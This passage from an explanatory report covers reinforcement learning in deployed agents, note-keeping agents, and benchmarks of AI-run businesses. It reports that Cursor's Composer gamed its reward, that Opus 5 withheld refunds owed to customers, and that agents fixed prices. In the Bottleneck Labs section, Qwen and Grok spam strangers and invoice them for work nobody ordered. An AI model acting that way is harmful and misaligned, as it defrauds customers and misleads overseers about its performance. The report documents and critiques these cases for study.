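In their later study, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added most of these challenges to four standard simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a moving cart, and making a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid walk. They trained two leading algorithms for 30,000 episodes on each task. Delays in observations and actions quickly reduced performance. Delayed rewards did little harm until the delay reached about 100 steps, except on the humanoid. When, after training, the researchers changed a detail such as the length of the pole, the agent often failed completely.

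They then combined the challenges. In the easy version, observations and actions arrived three steps late and rewards ten steps late. Sensors occasionally failed, and some of the robots' dimensions varied slightly between episodes. Either algorithm could handle any one of these problems almost perfectly. The table shows the average scores, out of 1,000, for one of the algorithms, D4PG, when it faced all the problems at once.

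| Combined challenges | Pole on cart | Walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

So an agent that can handle small problems separately may fail when they occur together. Even these tests were easier than the real world, because the agents could still restart 30,000 times and the combined version left out safety limits and conflicting goals. But the algorithms weren't designed for such conditions, and newer methods may do better.

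### Learning from records

An agent can avoid dangerous experiments by learning from what others have done. In *offline RL*, it trains on a fixed set of records, such as five years of a shop's prices and sales, and takes no actions until training is over.

The main difficulty is that the agent can't check its estimates for actions that aren't in the records. Suppose it considers ten prices that nobody has tried. All ten would earn the same as the current price, but the agent's estimates are typically wrong by 100 dollars a week in either direction. The agent will choose the price with the highest estimate, and that estimate will be about 154 dollars too high on average. In ordinary RL, the agent would try the price, earn less than expected and correct the estimate, but in offline RL the error stays and also distorts the estimates for earlier decisions.

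Some methods therefore limit the agent to actions similar to those in the records. Others, such as critic-regularised regression, estimate the advantage of each recorded action and copy only the actions that turned out better than expected. If a former manager ordered too much milk in winter but the right amount in summer, the agent can copy only the summer orders.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested selective imitation on records from agents that had reached about 75% of full performance. It learned to control the walker and the four-legged robot reasonably well but failed on the other two tasks. D4PG, which has no protection against untested actions, failed on all four when it had to learn from records. When the records came from systems with the easy combination of challenges, selective imitation produced useful results only on the four-legged robot.

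Offline RL can therefore sometimes combine the best past decisions into a better policy. But if the shop has never opened on Sundays, its records can't show how many people would come.

### Practising inside a learned model

Another approach is to use the records to build a simulator. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* describes Dreamer 4, which learned to find diamonds in Minecraft without playing the game during training. Its only experience of the game was 2,541 hours of recorded human play, or about 106 days. Training had three stages:

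1. A network learned to predict the next video frames from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The agent learned to imitate the players and to predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe.
3. It practised those tasks by RL inside the network's predictions, starting from situations in the recordings. A penalty kept it from straying too far from what it had learned by imitation.

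The researchers then tested it in 1,000 real 60-minute games, giving it a fixed sequence of tasks that led to the diamond. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. Practice inside the model helped most with the hardest items. Another agent, which started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only imitated the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

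Dreamer 4's predecessor, DreamerV3, had to learn through live play and found diamonds in 0.4% of episodes. It had no human examples to learn from, but it played an easier version of the game. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn a long sequence of tasks from recorded data alone, though not yet reliably.

Such a model needs relatively few examples of decisions. It predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when the researchers kept the record of keys and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours. A shop likewise has far more footage of customers than records of deliberate changes.

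However, the model used only the last 9.6 seconds of play to make each prediction, so objects that had been out of sight for longer could change. That window is long enough to practise breaking a block but far too short to try out a lease. As with any simulator, the agent may also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI for robots, warns that this can make a policy look much better than it is.

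### Robots that learn from their own attempts

An agent eventually has to find out what happens in the real world. Earlier robots needed a lot of practice. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that QT-Opt used more than 580,000 real grasps to learn to pick up objects.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence needed far fewer attempts because it started with a robot model that already had broad training. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, first trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. It then practised folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. People judged whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes took over the controls to correct a mistake. The reward at each step was

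$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where C_fail is a large number. A second network learned to predict the return, which for a successful attempt is just the number of steps left, with a minus sign. Suppose it expects 60 more seconds of work before the robot smooths a sleeve, and 50 seconds after a movement that takes two. The movement has saved eight seconds, so it has a positive advantage.

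The method, called RECAP, labels actions in the training data as "positive" or "negative" according to their advantage, and always labels human corrections as positive. The robot model trains on all the data, including the failures, and learns what each kind of action looks like. When it goes back to work, it is instructed to produce positive actions.

On the hardest laundry task and on espresso, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised successes per hour by 50% for folding T-shirts and shorts. Box assembly took more experience, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

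These results are strong evidence that real-world RL can work with hundreds or thousands of attempts instead of hundreds of thousands. But the robots could start again after a mistake. A person put the crumpled shirt back or fetched a new sheet of cardboard, and every attempt had a time limit of ten minutes or less. Amin and colleagues also note that the robots explored little, relying on chance variation and human corrections to discover anything new.

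The robots didn't learn during an attempt, either. The company collected a batch of attempts, retrained the model and redeployed it. *Physical AI* explains that developers can use the pause to test each new policy before relying on it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a system called LWD that pools experience from several robots, which can shorten the wait for data.

### Products that learn from their users

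The software company Cursor can pool far more experience. Its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. At that rate, Cursor needs less than three seconds to collect 12,000 observations, which would take the shop four months.

Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains how the company retrains the model on users' reactions. In a simplified version of the reward, the model earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

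$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The update formula requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor must release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. One cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the model had mostly learned not to make suggestions that users would reject.

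Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company could release a retrained version about every five hours, after checking that it hadn't become worse on a set of tests. In a comparative test with real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

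Composer also learned to cheat. Cursor at first discarded attempts in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor corrected the reward in both cases. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use because users notice bad work, but users can notice it only after they have received it.

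This is the clearest example of a language model learning on the job, and it depends on conditions that most jobs lack. A bad code suggestion wastes only a moment of the user's attention, and the model gets feedback on millions of similar decisions almost immediately. Composer's users usually respond within an hour. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, since users will then judge a finished result.

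### Why most deployed models don't change

Most language models keep the same weights after deployment. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, give several reasons for this. Each update requires training equipment, can damage existing skills, and must be followed by new evaluation and safety tests. Researchers call the damage to existing skills *catastrophic forgetting* and have known about it since 1989. One model also typically serves many customers, so teaching it the habits of a single shop would require a separate version for that shop.

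An agent can instead learn by keeping notes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes both routes with one formula:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the harness stores (such as notes and saved procedures), and e is new experience. U is the method that turns experience into changes. In most deployed agents, θ stays the same and only s changes.

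Tablan and colleagues tested how much an agent improves by keeping notes. They gave it 97 tasks, each a simulated conversation with a bank customer, and it had to find the bank's rules in about 700 documents. The agent attempted every task four times and could write down a rule for next time after each attempt. With Mistral Large, an open model, the agent succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without notes when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was shown the correct actions after each failure. With these corrections, it solved 22 of the 84 tasks that it had never solved without notes. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, improved its success rate from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections.

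Notes written by one model can also help another. Mistral Large's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points when it used Sonnet 5's notes, and Sonnet 5's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral Large's notes. A shop owner could therefore switch to a new model without losing everything the old one had learned.

The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system. More importantly, the agent repeated the same tasks, and each correction contained the solution to one of them. The experiment shows that notes help an agent avoid repeating a mistake, but provides less evidence about how the agent would handle a new request.

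The *Continual Learning Exam* is closer to a real job. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five different assignments that build on one another. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The *Exam* tested 17 combinations of model and harness, all with fixed weights and stored notes. The best, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. Detailed feedback and a second try after each failure raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

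These totals don't show how much the agents learned. An agent that never improved and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would complete 24% of the tasks and pass 46% of all assignments, since a failure also rules out the later assignments in that task. Opus 5's results were almost exactly the same. If later assignments are harder, though, a steady pass rate would be a sign of learning. Running the same agents with their notes erased after each assignment would show how much the notes help.

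Notes work best for knowledge that can be put into words, such as a refund rule or a customer's allergy. They lose details when summarized, and they can't supply an ability the model lacks. In earlier tests of the banking tasks, the best models succeeded only about 40% of the time even when given the relevant documents. Similarly, a robot that has written down "fold the collar more gently" still needs to be able to control its grip.

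### Does an agent need a long life of its own?

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn mostly from their own experience. They expect powerful agents to learn from long streams of experience instead of short episodes. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for months and adjust its advice based on the results.

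Silver and Sutton mainly argue that human data limits what models can learn. Models have used up much of the best text, and text can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. Relying on human judges is also limiting, because they may undervalue a good strategy, as with AlphaGo's Move 37. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded* rewards, which measure consequences in the world, such as a resting heart rate, exam results or profit. The user would choose the goal, and a network would combine the relevant measurements into a reward and adjust it when the user was dissatisfied.

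Silver and Sutton's best evidence comes from mathematics and games. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another hundred million through RL, which helped it reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. But both programs had exact rules and reliable checks, and their mistakes had no lasting consequences. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing agents never moved from simulation to open-ended problems. The robots and Cursor's models are better evidence that agents can use RL to learn from real consequences, though only over minutes or hours.

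The opposing view is that an agent does not need such a long education. A model trained in enough different environments may learn how to figure out any new one, including a particular shop, and it can keep whatever else it needs to learn in its context and notes. The best evidence for this is GPT-6 Astra, which mastered the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights. The banking experiment also supports it, since a few notes produced large gains without retraining. However, the games had fixed rules, and Cursor's engineers found that the user is the hardest part of a training environment to imitate. A shop would be even harder to simulate because it has customers, suppliers and rivals.

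The two sides are closer than they seem, because Silver and Sutton accept in a footnote that an agent may learn from experience by adapting within its context, without changing its weights. There are therefore two separate disagreements, over whether an agent needs long experience of its own job and whether that experience has to change its weights.

An experiment could address both. Researchers would have copies of one model each run the same simulated business for several years, with market changes that the model's training hadn't covered. One copy would lose its memory every night, one would keep notes, and one would keep notes and update its weights. A fourth copy would also lose its memory every night, but would first receive extra training in varied businesses, using as much computation as the weight updates. All four would regularly face new problems, along with old ones to check for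 forgetting.

If the forgetful copy with extra training matched the others, Silver and Sutton would be wrong about the need for long experience. If the copy with notes kept improving as fast as the one that updated its weights, experience would matter but updating weights on the job would not. The case for updating weights would be strongest if notes stopped helping after a few months while the copy that updated its weights kept improving.

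## How well do agents run a business?

Running a business requires most of the abilities that earlier sections covered separately, and the result is measured by the money left at the end. An agent has to pay for stock and advertising long before it knows whether anyone will buy. It can see what customers paid but not what they would have been willing to pay, and rivals copy or undercut whatever works. Profit leaves out harm to other people, as an earlier section explained, but it can be measured without relying on anyone's judgment. Researchers have tested agents in simulated companies, which they can restart, and in real ones.

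### A vending machine for a simulated year

The best-known simulation is Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup founded in 2023 to prepare for organizations that AI runs without people (IntuitionLabs, *Andon Labs · Project Vend*). An agent starts with 500 dollars and runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, negotiates, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The second version added suppliers who try to cheat the agent, late or failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). The score is the money the agent holds after a simulated year, averaged over five runs.

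Scores have risen from just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro to just over $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. GPT-5.1 did worse than both, mainly because it trusted its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier that turned out to be out of business, and it bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average of $11,182, according to both Inc. Russia and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

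Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would make about 63,000 dollars, so Opus 5 reached 18% of that. No person earned the 63,000, though. Andon Labs calculated it as roughly 206 dollars a day for 302 days, which tells us how much money the simulated market contains but not how well a human owner would do. Opus 5's own figure also needs a correction. It deliberately ignored customers who were due refunds, according to Inc. Russia, so some of the money belonged to them. (In a version with several competing machines, agents also fixed prices, which a later section describes.)

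### CEO-Bench: a software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), designed at Princeton University, tests agents on a business that never becomes routine, whereas running a vending machine does once the agent has found good suppliers and products. The agent runs NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with one million dollars and no customers. The agent's score is the company's cash at the end, but if cash falls below zero, the company is bankrupt and the run stops.

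The agent writes Python programs that call 34 tools. With these it can set prices, buy advertising, pay for product development, add server capacity or negotiate with large customers. It can also search a database of 19 tables that record orders, cancellations, support requests and payments. When it has finished, it moves the clock forward by a week.

Customers belong to 26 groups with different budgets and standards, and the agent has to pay for market research to discover some of the groups. A customer will subscribe if the product's quality, as that customer perceives it, is at least the quality they require at the price. Their satisfaction S follows the difference between the two with a delay:

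$$S_t = \lambda S_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\left(Q_t - Q^{\text{req}}(C_t)\right)$$

Here Q is perceived quality, C is the price, Q^req is the quality the customer requires at that price, and λ sets how slowly opinions change. If λ were 0.9, only about half the effect of a sudden drop in quality would show up in satisfaction within a week. Satisfaction affects the company's reputation, and reputation multiplies the number of new customers each advertising dollar brings in. An agent that cuts customer support therefore saves money immediately but may lose sales for months.

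The agent never sees customers' satisfaction, the quality they expect or which advertising channel works best for each group. It has to infer these from sales, cancellations and complaints on a simulated social network. A competitor also keeps raising the quality that customers expect. If the agent improves the product for everyone, the competitor can match 20% to 50% of the accumulated improvement at a time, but improvements for a single group are harder to copy.

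Almost all of this follows fixed rules because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid a weakness they see in Vending-Bench, where a language model plays the suppliers and an agent can persuade it with unrealistic promises.

### Most of the agents lost money

The researchers ran 16 models three times each and reported the best run. The table shows five of them and a simple rule that uses no language model.

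| | Cash at the end of the best run | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |

The other 11 models either finished their best run with less than 100,000 dollars or went bankrupt every time.

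Reporting only the best of three runs makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. An agent that succeeds one time in three has a 70% chance of at least one success in three attempts, but a business owner gets only one attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190. Its average over the three runs is still 3.8 million dollars, but the average hides the failures, as it does for the yearly deal that either doubles a shop's cash or bankrupts it. Based on the average survival time that Chen and colleagues report, Fable 5's failed run lasted 385 days, so an agent can stay in business for a year and still fail.

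The three successful models made their money in different ways. Opus 4.8 built up a large customer base early, then let it fall to zero around the middle of the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had no customers left by day 420. Fable 5 kept a smaller group of customers into the final week. Letting customers go near the end can make sense under these rules because only cash counts on day 500, though a real company would still want to keep them. Opus 4.8 lost its customers much too early even for the simulation, and had nobody to sell to for the rest of the run.

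Stronger models also targeted their spending more precisely. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular groups, compared with 51% for Opus 4.8 and 11% for Grok 4.20, which went bankrupt in every run. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 predicted their cash four weeks ahead more accurately than three weak models did, and put more of their advertising money into the best channel. On day 469, Fable 5 wrote a program that calculated when each batch of customers would next pay and how much cash would be left if 10%, 15% or 35% of them cancelled. The older Opus 4.7 mostly responded to trouble by spending less and waiting. There are too few models to tell which of these habits caused the difference in results.

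### Is the simple rule a fair rival?

The rule that beat every model is simple. On the first day it sets the prices of three subscription plans at 12, 25 and 55 dollars, and it never changes them. It serves a single group of customers and spends 6,000 dollars a day improving the product for that group, plus 200 improving it for everyone. From day 20 it also spends 750 dollars a day on advertising. It adds or removes server capacity in small steps, increases spending on support as customers arrive, and stops its optional spending if cash falls to 100,000 dollars. It does no market research, doesn't negotiate and doesn't react to the competitor.

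The rule could keep this up for about 130 days with no income before reaching its cash limit, excluding server costs. So it makes a large early investment and sticks with it, which many of the models failed to do.

But the rule had advantages that the models lacked. The people who wrote it had also written the simulator. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the rule, each for the full 500 days, and reported the best. All 24 ran with the same random seed as the models, which meant the same underlying sequence of chance events, so the rule in effect had 12,000 days of practice in the market where it was tested. It also took the best advertising channel from a table in the simulator that the models couldn't see. An agent guessing at random would put only 20% of its money in the right channel.

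The comparison between the rule and the models is therefore unfair. The rule is more useful as proof that at least 15.8 million dollars was available to a company that hardly adapted to anything, so the models didn't fail because the task was hopeless. A fairer test would choose the rule's settings using other random seeds, make the rule work out the best channel from its own sales, and then run the rule and the models on seeds that were new to both.

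The researchers also estimate that an ideal strategy could finish with about $2.2 billion. They assumed that the company wins and keeps customers in all 26 groups at the highest prices those customers would pay, then roughly halved the result to allow for friction. Nobody has shown a strategy that comes close to this figure, so it is a weak benchmark.

### Less competition, less time and different software

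Chen and colleagues changed the test in three ways to see what made it hard. First, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, they weakened the competitor. The task generally got easier as the competitor got weaker, and much easier when they removed it. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping up with a changing market, which fits the findings in earlier sections about agents trained in environments that change little.

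Chen and colleagues then cut the run to 50 days and told the agents to maximise cash by the end. Every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. They conclude that models are weak at coordinating decisions even towards a short-term goal.

That conclusion is doubtful, because 50 days may be too short to make any profit. Customers pay every 30 days, so a subscriber pays at most twice in that time. Fable 5's best full-length run had fallen to about $626,000 on day 30 but later grew to $12.6 million. The winning rule doesn't start advertising until day 20. Over 50 days, the best strategy might be to spend almost nothing, and an agent that invested sensibly for the long term would appear to fail.

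Still, GPT-5.5 made money in 50 days in an earlier version of the experiment, according to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*. Running the experiment with a company that does nothing, and again with a rule tuned for 50 days, would show how much an agent could reasonably have earned.

The third change was to the harness. At the start of every simulated week, the harness in the main experiment erased the record of the agent's actions and kept only the instructions and a file of notes the agent could edit. When the researchers instead ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two widely used programming harnesses, both models took far fewer turns per simulated day and earned less. Chen and colleagues suspect that these harnesses contain instructions written for software work. An agent that treats running a company as a programming task may stop as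 soon as the code runs.

### How stable are the rankings?

The results also changed a lot between two versions of the study. In June 2026, The Decoder reported that the best runs ended with $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5, and that all three beat the rule. In the July revision, Fable 5 drops to $12.6 million, Opus 4.8 to $2.4 million and GPT-5.5 to $33,000.

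The rule finished with 15.76 million both times, which suggests that the simulated market had changed little. The difference may come from how the agents ran, or from chance, since each model had only three runs. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) also mention in *CEO-Bench*, the project's June web page, that one of Fable 5's runs stopped because the model refused to continue. In Fable 5's other two runs, Opus 4.8 sometimes answered in its place.

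The ranking changes again on Vending-Bench 2, another simulated business. Fable 5 leads CEO-Bench, but it ended its year on Vending-Bench 2 with about 5,700 dollars, well behind the older Opus 4.6. These results probably show that the best models of mid-2026 can sometimes build a profitable simulated company and that weaker ones can't. They can't show which of two strong models would make the better manager. CEO-Bench's July results also leave out the newest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have since run businesses with real money.

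### Shops in real offices

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs began testing agents with real customers in an experiment called Project Vend. In the first phase, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reported that Claude ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Claude also sold metal cubes below cost.

Other Andon Labs shops did little better. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's agents used tools well and could handle small tasks, but struggled with long-term planning and often put pleasing customers ahead of profit. None had made a meaningful profit, even though people regularly stepped in to help.

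One agent decided to sell credits at its happy-hour price, which the report compares to a loan on terrible terms. Suppose the happy-hour discount is 20%. A customer pays 8 dollars for a credit today and uses it a week later for a drink that normally costs 10. The sale looks good on the day, but the shop has in effect borrowed 8 dollars at 25% interest for the week.

For the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools. The agent running the shop had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and a second agent acted as its chief executive. Anthropic reported that the shop mostly stopped losing money.

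The improvement did not hold up with tougher customers. In December 2025, Anthropic's *red team*, whose job is to look for weaknesses, set up a similar kiosk with journalists at the Wall Street Journal. This agent also had a chief executive. Futurism reports that it started with 1,000 dollars and ruined its business by ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. As with the Go programs in an earlier section, good results against ordinary opponents had given little indication of what would happen once people looked for a weakness.

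### Seven agents with 300 dollars each

In all of these shops, people had chosen the business and supplied a building full of customers. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents had to choose a business and find customers themselves. Each had 72 hours, a bank account with $300, an unlocked computer, an email address and a way to take payments. They were told to make as much money as possible, starting at once.

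Together the agents earned nothing, apart from 5 dollars that Grok 4.5 paid itself, and spent about 360 dollars of their capital. Running the models cost another 2,800 dollars, or 400 per agent. To cover this, an agent would have had to earn more than its starting capital in three days.

Qwen 3.8 set up a service that checks public software for faults. It emailed free reports to the software's owners until its email provider blocked it, then paid for a second provider, which soon blocked it too. It then noticed that the payment company Stripe emails every invoice to the customer. Qwen sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599 each, $12,350 in total, to people who had ordered nothing, billing them for work it hadn't done. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that an invoice was a legitimate way to make a sale.

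Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite résumés. It collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from a public forum, and one job seeker complained of getting roughly three emails a day. When it reached its own email limit, it too sent invoices, worth 81 dollars, which brought the total to 12,431 dollars. When Bottleneck Labs found out, it stopped both agents and cancelled every invoice.

Most of the others did very little. Almost every agent chose to sleep most of the time, and Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight. GPT-5.6 Sol offered to repair web pages within 48 hours and sent 20 messages, but got no replies.

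The missing revenue supports only limited conclusions. The seven agents' advertisements were shown only 76 times, and only 11 real visitors came to their sites. If a good new shop sells to 2% of its visitors, there is an 80% chance that none of 11 visitors will buy anything. The 2,797 emails are better evidence. If each had a 1 in 500 chance of producing a sale, the chance of no sales at all would have been well under 1%. The agents had thoroughly tested spam but had hardly tried any other way of selling.

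The invoices show poor judgement rather than bad luck or a lack of skill. Qwen met an obstacle, found a way around it that few people would think of, and carried it out without help, but it didn't foresee that strangers would be angry and wouldn't pay.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs ran a larger experiment of this kind at the end of November 2026, with newer models and stricter rules. In MMM-Bench (Make Me a Million-Bench), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with 1,000 dollars apiece. Each business also received resources including a US bank account, a debit card, web hosting and the ability to create further agents (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Nobody was allowed to help the agents. They couldn't contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them, which ruled out the methods of Qwen and Grok. They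 had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the result for each one, and the averages follow from these:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
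| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Astra took first place without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, according to Faisal. 新智元's Chinese-language report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) explains that Astra had concluded that doing nothing would give the highest profit. Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data.

Astra's forecast was still correct. A business that left its 1,000 dollars in the bank would have beaten all 15. Astra's business lost less than Claude's in 21 of the 25 possible pairings, so the ranking isn't pure chance. But over 77 hours, an agent ranks high mostly by not spending, which an owner could do without an agent.

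Claude's best sellers, Santa Picked Up and Rescheck Desk, made four sales each, while Same Day Funeral Programs made two and lost 503 dollars, the most of any business. 新智元 puts revenue at 698 dollars, or about 60 dollars a sale, and Claude's five businesses must have spent roughly 150 dollars for each sale. Three days is too short to tell whether that is a bad sign. If the money went on one-time costs, such as registering a web address or building a site, the next ten sales might be profitable, but if nearly all of it went on advertisements, each further sale would lose money too, unless the agent found cheaper ways to reach people.

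They also don't give Astra's ideas much of a trial. Suppose each visitor costs one dollar in advertising and one visitor in a hundred buys. A business with 65 visitors then has a 52% chance of selling nothing. Five such businesses would all sell nothing only 4% of the time, so Astra's offers or advertisements were probably worse than these assumptions, but 65 visitors were too few to test any one business properly. Agents also had no time to use what they had learned by Thursday.

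### What would a better test look like?

These experiments with real money have much the same gaps. Each model ran between one and five businesses, so a single bad idea or lucky customer can change its place in the ranking. The businesses lasted about three days, but many good companies lose money for their first few months. No people started businesses under the same rules, so we can't tell whether an average loss of 203 dollars is poor, ordinary or rather good. Most human founders with 1,000 dollars, 77 hours and no permission to email strangers would probably lose money too.

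A better experiment would give the same money and rules to agents and to people with some business experience, and let them run for at least six months. It would count the cost of the models and of the people's time, and include a business that does nothing, as a baseline that any useful agent should beat. The longer a business runs, the more it depends on abilities that short tests leave out, such as keeping customers, noticing changes in demand and dropping a plan that has stopped working. Andon Labs lists a market, a café and a radio station among its real-world projects. Monthly accounts from businesses like these, with a record of every time a person stepped in, would be more useful than another three-day contest.

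None of the experiments tested whether an agent can learn to run a business from reward. The researchers didn't train the models on NovaMind, vending machines or funeral programmes, although the models' developers may have trained them on similar simulations. The results mostly reflect how well a model can plan, keep notes and apply general skills to a new business.

The simple rule was the only policy that used reward from CEO-Bench itself. Picking the best of 24 versions by final cash is a very crude form of trial-and-error learning, but it was enough to finish first. An agent trained with RL on thousands of runs of NovaMind might do far better. Researchers could then have that agent and a copy of the same model without the training each run a company with different customers, prices and rivals. Comparing their earnings would show whether the trained agent had learned something about business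 or only how to run NovaMind.

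## Do rising scores on long tasks show that the gap is closing?

The business experiments suggest that agents still have a long way to go, but METR's time horizons suggest that they are improving very fast. GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded half the time at software tasks that took people about four minutes. By April 2026, the figure for the best model was 17 hours, according to One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*. That is eight doublings in about three years. Whether agents also came closer to running a shop or a research project depends on how similar such work is to METR's tasks.

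### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. To time most of them, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks under the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

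$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here P is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, T₅₀ is the time horizon at 50% success, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 0.86, the horizon at 80% success is a fifth of the horizon at 50%, a ratio typical of METR's results. The calculation doesn't include the agent's running time, so the horizon measures difficulty and not hours of unattended work.

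A 50% success rate at a given task length is also an average, and an agent's chances can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An owner who gives such an agent a two-hour job may therefore find that it fails however many times it tries.

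### How reliable is the trend?

From 2019 onwards, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days. From 2023 the doubling time was 131 days, and from 2024 it was 89 days. These rates would multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17 in a year.

The choice of tasks affects these rates. With its earlier suite of 170 tasks, METR had calculated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new suite lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper although neither model had changed.

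Estimates for single models are much less certain. Understanding AI gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, which equals 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. The interval is wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate its limit. This also makes the estimate more sensitive to small decisions in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

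In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. It had timed people on five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cheating by models also adds uncertainty, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

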